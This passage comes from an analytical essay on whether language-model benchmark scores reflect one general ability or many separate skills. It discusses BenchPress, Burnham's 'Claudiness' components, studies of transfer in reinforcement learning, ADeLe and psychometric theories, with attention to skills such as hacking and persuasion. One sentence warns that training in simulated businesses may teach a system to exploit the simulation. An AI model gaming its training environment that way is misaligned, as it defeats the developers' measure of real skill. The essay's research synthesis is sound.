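They gathered published scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled 7.6% of the cells in the table. They merged near-identical versions of the same model or benchmark, since a score is easy to predict from that of a near-copy. Then they kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled (2,604 of 11,172).

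To find out how many dimensions the table has, they hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them using different numbers of factors. Two factors worked best. The first is effectively a general capability factor. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction, and 131 still correlate positively with it when published scores alone are used. The second separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. It has little to do with how good a model is, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranks above GPT-5.5 on it.

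Zeng and Papailiopoulos also analyzed blocks of the table with no missing scores, where two components explained between 91% and 98% of the variance. But these blocks are tiny. The one with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks but only six models, so five components would explain all the variance whatever the scores were.

The predictor itself first converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. It puts all benchmarks on a common scale and then estimates each missing cell as

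overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The two u values describe the model and the two v values describe the benchmark. The predictor fits them to the known cells, with a penalty for large values, and converts the results back into ordinary scores. Each model also has its own offset, so the predictor describes it with three numbers.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 for guessing the benchmark's average. In their comparison of methods, the median error as a percentage of the true score was 15.6% for guessing the average, 11.8% after adjusting for the model's overall strength, and 7.8% for BenchPress. This suggests that overall strength accounts for just under half of the improvement, and finer patterns in which models do well on which benchmarks account for the rest.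 The estimate is rough and probably understates general capability's contribution somewhat, because the adjustment is crude and models have taken different sets of tests.

| Scores known for the model | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| A random half | 4.6 |
| Five selected benchmarks | 3.93 |
| One random score, with only older models in the table | 9.20 |
| Five random scores, with only older models in the table | 4.83 |
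| Ten random scores, with only older models in the table | 2.57 |

The five selected benchmarks are GPQA Diamond (graduate science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles with coloured grids). The 3.93 figure understates the error because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five using the same table on which they measured the error. The tests on 27 newer models, which used only models released earlier, are more realistic. But all the figures below the first row count known scores as predictions with no error, which matters most when ten scores are known. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores, so almost half of its "predictions" were bound to be perfect, and its median error was 0.5.

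One experiment supports the single-ability view more directly. For each of 43 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid all the others in the same category, so that BenchPress had to predict a mathematics score, for example, without any other mathematics scores. Its error didn't change significantly. That is hard to explain if mathematical skill develops separately from other skills, but easier to explain if developers improve all skills at about the same rate, because then any benchmark can be used to predict any other.

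The method also works on other data. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, its median error was 4.43 points. It beat simple guessing on two tables built from other public collections too, though only modestly on HELM, where its error was 2.9 points and that of guessing was 4.1.

### Where the predictions fail

A median error of 4.6 points means that half the errors are larger, and some are much larger. To contain the actual score 90% of the time, Zeng and Papailiopoulos need an interval about 27 points wide, even with their best estimate of which predictions to trust. On many benchmarks, that covers the gap between a mediocre model and a leading one. BenchPress is more reliable at ranking models than at predicting their scores. If two models' actual scores on a benchmark differ by at least five points, it puts them in the right order 92% of the time.

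Prediction errors are larger for weak models, models without reasoning training and models with no close match in the table. The typical error is about 40 times larger for the hardest model to predict than for the easiest. Benchmarks are harder to predict when their scores vary widely or few models have been tested on them.

Scores are also harder to predict on a benchmark without a close neighbour, meaning another benchmark on which models score in nearly the same pattern. Almost every benchmark in the table has one, and the median correlation with the nearest neighbour is 0.97. The lowest nearest-neighbour correlation is 0.62, for a collection of safety tests, and a test of finding information in long documents has 0.68. For HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, the strongest correlation is negative, at −0.79, with a task of tracing connections through a long text. Zeng and Papailiopoulos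 caution that some of the high correlations are artefacts. A test of professional work and a test of web search correlate at 0.99, but only five models have results on both, all of them at the frontier.

BenchPress can't show whether a skill outside the table has a neighbour in it. The hidden benchmarks are of the same kinds as the visible ones, mostly mathematics, coding, knowledge and computer tasks with a definite right answer. They include a hacking benchmark but none for persuasion, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos list robotics as untested. Predicting a model's physics exam score from its mathematics exam score is useful, but it gives little evidence about whether the model could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

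Even within coding and research, good benchmark scores may not translate into good performance on real work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from the ECI and from time horizons greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks AI systems can complete. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than a benchmark with automatic scoring. His argument is about extrapolating from the scores, so models could still rank in the same order on real work.

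### Why general ability might transfer

The data cover only the kinds of tests people have run, so any claim about other skills needs a theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, based his on human evolution. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, each by instinct. Humans can build both and have also gone to the Moon, although natural selection never rewarded anyone for building rockets. Whatever made our ancestors better at living in small groups also made physics and engineering possible. Bostrom's argument from human brain size draws on the same history.

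The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued for this view in 2023, starting from IQ. People who do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, tend to do well on the verbal section, with a correlation of about 0.72. He argued that "intelligence" is a useful word for whatever such results have in common, even if that turns out to be several things. He thought AI supported this, because developers had made models better at almost everything by adding computing power and data, without designing each skill.

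A reply to Alexander replaces IQ with a "football quotient". Among people, knowing the rules of football is probably correlated with playing well, because those who play also learn the rules. GPT-4 could have passed a written exam on football but couldn't have kicked a ball, while a trained monkey might have been able to kick the ball but not pass the exam. People's abilities correlate partly because nearly everyone has eyes, hands, a long-term memory and a language, but AI systems don't all have the same parts. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-4 controlled a character in the video game Minecraft by writing code. It mined diamonds but couldn't build a house because it couldn't see what it was building.

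Alexander's defenders answer that human brains use much the same kind of neuron throughout, which may be why intelligence correlates even with reaction time. Computing power could likewise improve every component of an AI system at once. Many models have also gained vision and the use of tools since 2023, so missing parts are less of an obstacle than they were. But developers had to add those parts, because more computing power alone wouldn't have given a text-only model vision.

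The evolutionary argument supports a claim about learning better than a claim about skill. Human brains made it possible to learn rocketry, but building the first rockets still took decades of study and failed launches.

### Training the skill that is missing

This suggests a weaker form of the single-ability view. General ability may not raise every skill directly, but a system that is good enough at AI research could train whatever skill it lacks, which is the "indirect reach" that Bostrom described. A low score in persuasion would then be reassuring only until the system trained that skill.

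Some evidence suggests that targeted training fills gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work by Zhang and colleagues that links the second factor in such tables to preparation, meaning how much a model has trained on the kind of task a benchmark contains. If so, a weakness on one side of that factor can come from too little training on that kind of task.

But being good at AI research doesn't remove the need for data, feedback and practice, which are much easier to get for some skills than for others. Of the four skills, they are probably easiest to get for hacking, because a system can practise on copies of real software and a program can check within seconds whether an attack worked. Feedback on planning is slower, because the result of a year-long plan isn't known for a year. Simulated businesses shorten the wait, but they may teach the system to exploit the simulation.

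A model can practise persuasion on simulated listeners, but it learns to persuade the simulation, and someone has to check whether real people respond in the same way. A company with millions of users has plenty of conversations to learn from, but it often doesn't know the outcome, such as how someone voted or whether they still believed the argument a month later.

To practise physical tasks, the system needs robots or a good simulator. Simulated robots can practise far faster than real ones, but small errors in the simulated friction or weight can make a movement fail on a real robot. Real robots wear out and break things, and somebody has to put objects back in place between attempts.

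A better researcher would get more out of each trial and build better simulators, so none of these obstacles is permanent, but they do affect the timing. A skill acquired in this way could stay low while the general score climbs, then rise quickly once a person or an AI sets up the training. The correlations among past models would be of little help in predicting when that will happen.

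## The view that developers raise many separate skills at once

The separate-skills view holds that targeted training could also explain why scores rise together. Models developed with the most money and data would do better at everything their developers work on, even if the skills had nothing in common. Greg Burnham contrasted this view with the single-ability view in his 2025 analysis of "Claudiness" for Epoch AI.

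### A general component and a Claude component

Burnham started from the scores behind the ECI, which cover 39 benchmarks. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used the best result for each model with several reasoning settings. Many cells in the table were still empty, so he filled each one with an average of the scores of the five most similar models, weighted by similarity. He then ran a principal component analysis.

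The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights are positive, and the 12 largest are fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30. When Burnham compared the components with those from random data, only one other stood out, and only barely. These are the benchmarks with the largest weights in that second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
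| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is good at agentic tasks, which take many steps, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models. The five lowest are all from OpenAI and include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component reflects a model's particular strengths rather than how good it is overall.

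Burnham's method of filling in missing scores may have strengthened this pattern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, the scores filled in for it are partly copied from theirs. Still, none of the four agentic benchmarks is among the 12 with the most weight in the first component, so they seem less closely tied to general capability than tests of science or mathematics.

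### Two worlds with nearly the same correlations

Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and developers have to work on each separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work.

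The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text, yet they beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

A table of scores can look almost the same in both worlds. Suppose that a model's skill at task j is

skillⱼ = B + uⱼ

where B is the developer's overall investment in the model and uⱼ is whatever is specific to that skill, including the developer's priorities. If the variance of B across models is four times that of each uⱼ, and the uⱼ are unrelated, then any two skills correlate at 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. This is the same correlation as in the earlier example with four tests. If B stands for an underlying ability instead of investment, the equation and the correlation stay the same.

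If a developer spends money only on improving coding, its models also get better at mathematics in the deep world, but not in the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham takes this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because the second component is hard to distinguish from noise. He also assumes that some learning carries over between tasks.

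A small second component is consistent with both the single-ability view and the contingent world. On the single-ability view, general capability largely sets the level of a model's skills, and Anthropic's choices shift the model's profile a little around that level. In the contingent world, every skill takes extra effort to develop, but the second component will still be small if developers compete on the same benchmarks and copy one another's priorities, because the uⱼ will then vary little between models. The component's size depends on how much developers' priorities differ as well as on how separate the skills are.

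Current models are still uneven in their skills, as GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering show. But the gaps are modest and consistent with both views.

Burnham thinks developers' spending may be better evidence. Developers invest heavily in specialized training data, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. An environment is a set of tasks, often in simulated software, on which a model can practise and get an automatic score. A developer would have less reason to pay for an accounting environment if more practice in mathematics made the model a better accountant anyway. However, Burnham gives no spending figures, and he points out that developers could be buying these environments even if the training generalizes very well. Practice on many different tasks might be the best way to train a single general ability.

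Burnham argues that in the contingent world, models can keep improving at everything, but someone has to pay for each percentage point on each benchmark, so broad progress lasts only as long as the investment. This matters for forecasts because a power-relevant skill that no developer trains could lag far behind the general score, and one that a single developer pays for could exceed it.

### Does training in one domain improve others?

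In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely. Researchers who train a model this way in one domain and test it in others get a more direct test than any factor analysis of whether skills rise together through a general capability or because developers train many separate skills at once. The test is more direct because the researchers choose which skill to train.

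Most of the gains from reinforcement learning are in areas close to the training data. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared 18 open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning, on tests that included law, finance and medicine. The researchers also trained models themselves on mathematics, coding and knowledge-heavy reasoning. In both parts of the study, the benefits were largely limited to the domains in the training data. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models trained on mathematics kept improving on new mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions, but gained only marginally in programming and science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

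*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found more transfer, but only for some skills. Models improved substantially at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other domains, but improved at logic, simulation and questions about tables mainly when trained on those tasks themselves. The study's explanation is that initial training includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so models already have the knowledge, and training in other domains can bring it out. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes the same division and adds that training on hard problems can badly damage performance on simpler, related ones.

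Results on a single test can vary a lot. In *Scaling Behaviors*, mathematics training marginally improved scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning*, training in other domains clearly improved them. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* cites HumanEval as a test on which accuracy can collapse.

Transfer is more common among agents, though still incomplete. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others that required different knowledge and actions. Most improved in the unfamiliar environments, but a large gap remained between these and their training environments, and some agents got worse. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), skills carry over better from training environments that give the agent richer information about its situation and require more complex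 planning. Adding a little irrelevant information to what the agent sees also helps, presumably because it has to learn what to ignore.

The type of training also affects how evenly skills improve. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared reinforcement learning on mathematics with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Fine-tuning sharply improved a few skills but made others worse than they were before it. Reinforcement learning produced a more even profile of skills, but its gains outside mathematics were still limited.

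Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks they moved in opposite directions. On a task called BoxNet, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not everything else. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Gemma had already been through instruction tuning and Qwen had not.)

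According to one study, a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies it prefers. The study compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts per question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy missing from the attempts at the same question before training, but 16 attempts are too few to tell a new strategy from a rare one.

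Their mathematical model describes how such a preference spreads to a problem outside the training data. With one training problem, it reduces to

p_new(after) ∝ p_new(before) × [p_train(after) / p_train(before)]^c

Here p_new is the probability that the model picks a given strategy on the new problem, p_train is the same probability for the training problem, and c measures how similar the two problems are in the model's internal representation. Suppose the model initially picks algebra and trial and error equally often on both problems, training raises algebra to 90% on the training problem, and c is 0.5. Algebra then rises to 75% on the new problem, and trial and error falls to 25%. This makes the model better at the new problem if the problem needs algebra, but worse if it needs trial and error.

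This fits neither of Burnham's worlds exactly. Training on one skill changes the others, so the skills aren't separate, but no single ability rises either. Overall, the experiments favour the separate-skills view for this kind of training, though mathematics, coding and science are a partial exception.

The same may not be true of the largest models. Cheng and colleagues used models with 12 and 14 billion parameters and trained them for 200 steps, whereas a leading developer can use many more environments at once. The experiments also provide little evidence about the initial training on text, in which one simple task seems to improve many skills. The deep world may better describe that stage, and the contingent world the training that follows. If so, skills could improve more independently of one another as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

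### Defining the abilities in advance

Factor analysis derives its dimensions from the scores, but Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) define the abilities first and then rate how much of each a question demands. They call their method ADeLe, for "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels", and describe it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in April 2026.

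It has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more of any particular ability. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. The levels are meant to rise by powers of ten, so at level 3 it should take a group of about 1,000 people to be 95% sure that at least one would answer correctly. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

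GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. To measure a model's logical reasoning, for example, they used only questions that demanded no other skill at a higher level than logic. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand and defined its ability as the level where it would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

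A profile of such abilities can explain why a model fails a question. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires a 4 in the second ability and the model has only a 2. Its strength in the third ability probably won't make up for that.

The 15 profiles contain evidence for both views. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, while reasoning depended more on whether the model had learned to work through problems step by step. Small models that had learned from a reasoning model's answers were better at reasoning but still knew less. Developers can evidently raise these two kinds of ability by different means, as the separate-skills view would predict. But reasoning models were also better at questions about other people's beliefs and intentions, which look quite unlike mathematics. This suggests transfer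 between skills, though the evidence comes from only about 300 questions.

To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model. Each program learned from its model's past successes and failures which ratings mattered. The table gives the AUC, which again measures how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The values are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

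| Ratings used | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six of the most informative | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Microsoft's article *ADeLe* says the method predicts how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which is not a percentage of correct predictions and comes from tasks the program had already seen. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.85.

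The bottom row of the table gives some support to the single-ability view. For that row, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The full set of ratings is clearly better than this single rating on known tasks. On new benchmarks, though, the single rating achieves about four fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing (0.20 out of 0.25), so a question's general difficulty seems to matter more there than the mix of abilities it requires. Zhou and colleagues expect the full set to do better on new benchmarks once the training questions cover more combinations of demands.

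They also object to factor analysis itself, and the ADeLe Team has put these objections most directly. Factor analysis can find only abilities in which the models differ. If every model in a generation can understand a paragraph and none can control a robot, neither skill will appear as a factor, however important it is. The factors can also change as new models arrive every few months, whereas the structure of human abilities is much more stable. Factor analysis also needs a wide variety of tests. Psychologists took decades to develop theirs, and the team points out that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

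Those are strong objections. The team also argues that models can't be "jagged", or surprisingly uneven, if they have just one to three underlying abilities. That argument is weaker, because a model with a high general score can still do much better or worse on particular tests than that score predicts.

ADeLe also does not show that its 18 abilities are separate. Zhou and colleagues report mostly low or moderate correlations between the scales, but these are correlations between the demands of questions rather than the abilities of models. A question can require a lot of logic and no knowledge of history even if every model that improves at one also improves at the other.

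### What an unusual test would show

Burnham suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual, with tasks that models haven't seen in training, and checking whether it correlates with the general component. If one ability drives performance on most tasks, the new test should correlate with that component about as strongly as established benchmarks do, right from the start. If skills are largely separate, the correlation should be weak at first and grow only when developers train for the test. The tasks would have to vary in difficulty, because if every model scored close to zero, the correlation would be low in either case. A moderate correlation would be hard to interpret, since almost any test requires a model to understand instructions.

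Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on. A task that looks strange to people may resemble the model's training data. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, a collection of well-known unusual tests would make skills look more separate than they are.

Persuasion is one candidate, because the large tables of scores leave it out. But models' training data includes many advertisements, speeches and arguments, and researchers have trained small models specifically to persuade. A high correlation between persuasion and general capability could therefore come from practice as well as from a shared ability. A low correlation would be more informative, provided the test could distinguish good persuaders from bad ones.

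## The view that the factor only summarises the tests and the models

A high correlation between persuasion and the usual benchmarks would not prove that one ability produces both. Psychologists have at least three explanations of the positive manifold that involve no general ability. All three could apply to language models, and they are the main support for the measurement view.

### Correlations without a general ability

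Godfrey Thomson's explanation is the easiest to work through. Suppose there are 1,000 elementary skills, all unrelated, and models differ in how much they have of each. Five tests each draw on 600 of these skills, picked at random, and a model's score on a test is the sum of its levels in those 600. Any two tests then have about 360 skills in common, because 60% of the skills in one will also be in the other. If each elementary skill has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 600, and the variation that two tests share comes to 360:

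r = 360 / √(600 × 600) = 0.6

If five tests all correlate at 0.6 with each other, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5, or 68%, of the variance. An analyst who saw only the scores would report a strong general factor, even though every skill in the example is tiny and independent of the others.

A one-factor analysis would even fit these scores almost perfectly. It requires the correlation between two tests to equal the product of their loadings, and in Thomson's model, tests that draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of the skills correlate at √p₁ × √p₂. The loadings √p₁ and √p₂ are the tests' correlations with the sum of all 1,000 skills, so the factor is just that sum. But Thomson's model is hard to refute, because nobody has a list of the elementary skills, for people or for language models.

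Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by growth. They borrowed equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. Skills start out unrelated, each with its own limit, but progress in one helps the others along. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, for example, and reading adds to the child's vocabulary. In a simplified version with two skills, growth ends at

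x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

where K₁ and K₂ are the unrelated limits and m is how much each skill adds to the other. If the limits vary equally, the skills correlate at 2m / (1 + m²), which is 0.6 when m is one third. For language models, m would stand for transfer during training. The reinforcement learning experiments found a fair amount of transfer between mathematics, coding and science and much less elsewhere, so m would have to differ from pair to pair. Where it is zero, a skill stays at its own limit however far the others rise.

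Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is more specific about what tests have in common. Each question calls on processes specific to its content and on executive ones, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Nearly all tests need the executive processes, so people who are weak in them do worse on nearly everything, and the theory holds that this overlap produces the general factor. Strength elsewhere can't fully make up for weak executive processes, since someone who loses track of a problem halfway will get it wrong however good they are at arithmetic. Keeping track of a long question may play the same part for language models. A model that loses track in half of all long questions can't score much above 50% on any test made up of them, whatever it knows.

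### A cause or an index

A causal factor would change all the scores if it changed. A statistical factor is more like a share index, which rises because share prices rise. Editing the index would not raise the prices. Krakauer quotes Savi and colleagues, who describe the general factor in people as this kind of index.

Diagrams in factor analysis can make a summary look like a cause. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, point out that an arrow from the general factor to narrower abilities implies causation, even though some researchers who use such diagrams don't believe the factor is a cognitive process. One of them was the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of the general factor. He thought that some general property of the brain, such as the speed of nerve signals, had to cause the correlations. But he denied that the factor itself was a psychological process,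 because it exists only as a pattern of differences between people. Hermann Ebbinghaus could study memory by experimenting on himself, but nobody could find a general factor by testing only one person or one language model.

There is some evidence of a common influence within individuals. Gignac and Szodorai describe an experiment in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions. When someone's working memory was better than usual, their memory for events tended to be better, though this link was weaker than the link found between people. A single underlying ability could explain this, but so could process overlap, since a bad night's sleep could weaken attention and therefore both kinds of memory.

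Language models have several things in common that could produce correlations. Each would have to vary in amount from model to model, because something identical in every model can't produce a correlation.

Training text is one possible reason why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Developers use overlapping collections of web pages that mix algebra, case law and computer code. A model trained on more of this text usually gets more of all three subjects, so it would do better on exams in all three even if nothing it learned about law helped with algebra.

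Another is architecture. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and a larger transformer is usually better at most of what it has trained on. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, and allowed for measurement error. On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, this model fitted better for its complexity than an ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared. But size can't be the whole explanation everywhere, because it left more than half the variance in the general factor unexplained in the sample that Ilić and Gignac used.

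Developers also tune their models to the same well-known benchmarks, and the people who design benchmarks know what current models can do. Krakauer notes that human testing has no such feedback loop.

These explanations lead to different expectations for an untested skill. If the cause is the amount of text, the skill should improve as long as the text contains a lot of it. If the cause is size, larger models should be better at the skill, provided they have trained on something relevant. If the cause is shared targets, the skill may not improve at all, because nobody is aiming at it.

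The analysts' choices also affect the result. Ilić and Gignac dropped questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test. This is normal practice and mostly makes each test more consistent, but it means the scores were already partly selected for agreement. The choice of benchmarks matters more. In Krakauer's data, short programming exercises and hard general-knowledge questions correlated at only 0.04, though that figure may be based on as few as five models.

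### Achievement and the ability to learn

Even if the factor reflects something general about the models, it could be general achievement, meaning what they have learned, rather than intelligence. Ilić and Gignac leave this open and call their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid taking a side, although Krakauer reports that they concluded it was achievement.

Gignac and Szodorai make the case for achievement. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to complete new tasks, under standard conditions and with objectively correct answers. A bar exam measures achievement, because candidates have studied for it. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Their paper describes two college students who could repeat 68 and 82 after some 250 hours of practice, and one later reached 106. Memory for digits is a standard part of intelligence tests, but these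 scores don't show that the students had become exceptionally intelligent. In other research, training on digits didn't even improve memory for letters.

Language models train on a lot of exam material, so their scores may be more like those 106 digits than like a first attempt. Ilić and Gignac partly answer this by noting that developers know not to train on the benchmarks themselves, so the exact questions may be new to the models. But a new question can still be of a very familiar kind. The study's tests of reasoning about new problems were also weak, since two of the three were about mathematics. The study therefore couldn't tell the two readings apart.

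François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, made a related distinction in 2019 between skill and the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. If one system plays chess well after ten games and another plays equally well after ten million, they have the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. As Krakauer summarises the argument, a developer can produce skill with enough training data. An ordinary table of benchmark scores doesn't show how much practice each score took.

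For a skill outside the table, the speed of learning may matter more than the current level. A system that learns quickly could become persuasive soon after someone gave it a reason to persuade and some feedback. Gignac and Szodorai object that Chollet's definition is too narrow, because learning efficiency is only one of 17 broad abilities in the standard model of human intelligence. Learning speed and current skill may also be hard to separate in practice. ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet designed to measure more than practised skill, is one of the five benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected to predict all the others. It may predict them because efficient learners also have the most skills, or because developers trained their models on similar puzzles.

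*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) drops intelligence from the explanation. It treats generality as learning many tasks, and argues that researchers should measure it directly by how many tasks a model can do and how reliably. On this approach, a model that does well on a hundred tasks still has to be tested on the next one.

### Whether two skills can rise at the same rate

Even the claim that persuasion "keeps pace" with general capability assumes that both have an interval scale, on which every unit is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that they don't. Benchmark scores mostly just rank models. A student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better.

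The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places all models on one line, but the distances between them depend on the S-shaped curve in its formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. The data give little reason to prefer this curve to others. In a comparison that Lewis cites from Epoch AI's paper, the S-shaped curve explained 86.4% of the variance and a straight line with cut-off ends explained 86.8%. If each benchmark can have its own shape of curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

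New benchmarks can also distort the scale. Lewis estimates that those released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where newer models are strongest. Some of the faster rise in the ECI since 2024 may therefore come from the tests, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive. He also suspects that the general factor would look weaker if people took the AI benchmarks and language models took IQ tests. The factor works within each group because human brains resemble one another and so do language models.

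Suppose three successive models can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person one, two and four hours, and persuade 20%, 30% and 40% of listeners.

| Skill and scale | First gain | Second gain | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, in hours | 1 | 2 | Speeding up |
| Hacking, in doublings | 1 | 1 | Steady |
| Persuasion, in percentage points | 10 | 10 | Steady |
| Persuasion, in log-odds | 0.54 | 0.44 | Slowing down |

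Log-odds, the units behind the S-shaped curve, are the logarithm of the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded. Hacking is either pulling ahead of persuasion or improving steadily alongside it, depending on the scales used. More testing of the same kind would not show which description is right.

Some comparisons hold on any scale. Both skills improved with each model, and the same model was best at both. The date on which each skill passes that of a human professional also stays the same, because stretching a scale doesn't change whether the model or the professional scores higher. Rank correlations don't change either, since they depend only on order. Epoch AI's scores for separate fields show that GPT-6 Astra stands higher relative to other models in mathematics than in software engineering, but not how much more mathematics than engineering it can do.

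One reader of Lewis's essay replied that even how to measure temperature took a long time to settle, and that engineers get by with imperfect models that connect what they can measure to what they need to know. Lewis allows that people can sometimes compare large gaps without a scale. Most would agree, for example, that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. It could also be reasonable to say that hacking had improved enormously while physical skill had hardly changed, but it would be much harder to defend a claim that the two had improved at the same rate.

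### How far prediction reaches without a cause

A general factor could be useful for predicting scores even if it doesn't cause them, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. BenchPress predicted hidden benchmark scores fairly well without any assumption about what causes them. Anyone who only wants to predict a model's score on another mathematics exam can ignore most of the dispute about causes.

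But a prediction of this kind holds only while the conditions that produced the correlation last. Memory for digits gives some indication of general intelligence among people who haven't practised, but almost none for the student who reached 106 digits. Similarly, if developers trained hard for a few influential benchmarks, the ECI could rise while becoming a less reliable predictor.

A skill of a new kind poses a different problem, which we can quantify with Thomson's model. A sixth test might also draw on 600 elementary skills, but with only some of them from the original 1,000. The rest would have nothing to do with the first five tests.

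| Share of the sixth test's skills taken from the original 1,000 | Correlation with each of the first five tests | Variance in the sixth test that the first component predicts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 53% |
| Half | 0.30 | 13% |
| One tenth | 0.06 | 0.5% |

The first five tests look the same in every row, with a first component that accounts for 68% of their variance. More tests of the same sort would make the estimate of that component more precise but would not show which row applies.

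Kearns tested how well two methods predict held-out benchmarks. The principal components that Ruan and colleagues had used overfitted the visible benchmarks and predicted the held-out ones less well than Kearns's own method, which treats model size separately. The held-out tasks were hard reasoning problems in text, which are easier to predict than whether a model can win an argument or pick up a cup.

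The theories at least suggest comparing what a skill requires with what the benchmarks test. Persuasion requires language comprehension and general knowledge, which the benchmarks cover well, and a sense of what a particular listener cares about, which they mostly don't. Controlling a robot's hand has much less in common with a written exam. Listing a skill's requirements helps in guessing which row of the table is closest to it.

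## Differences between models and changes within one model line

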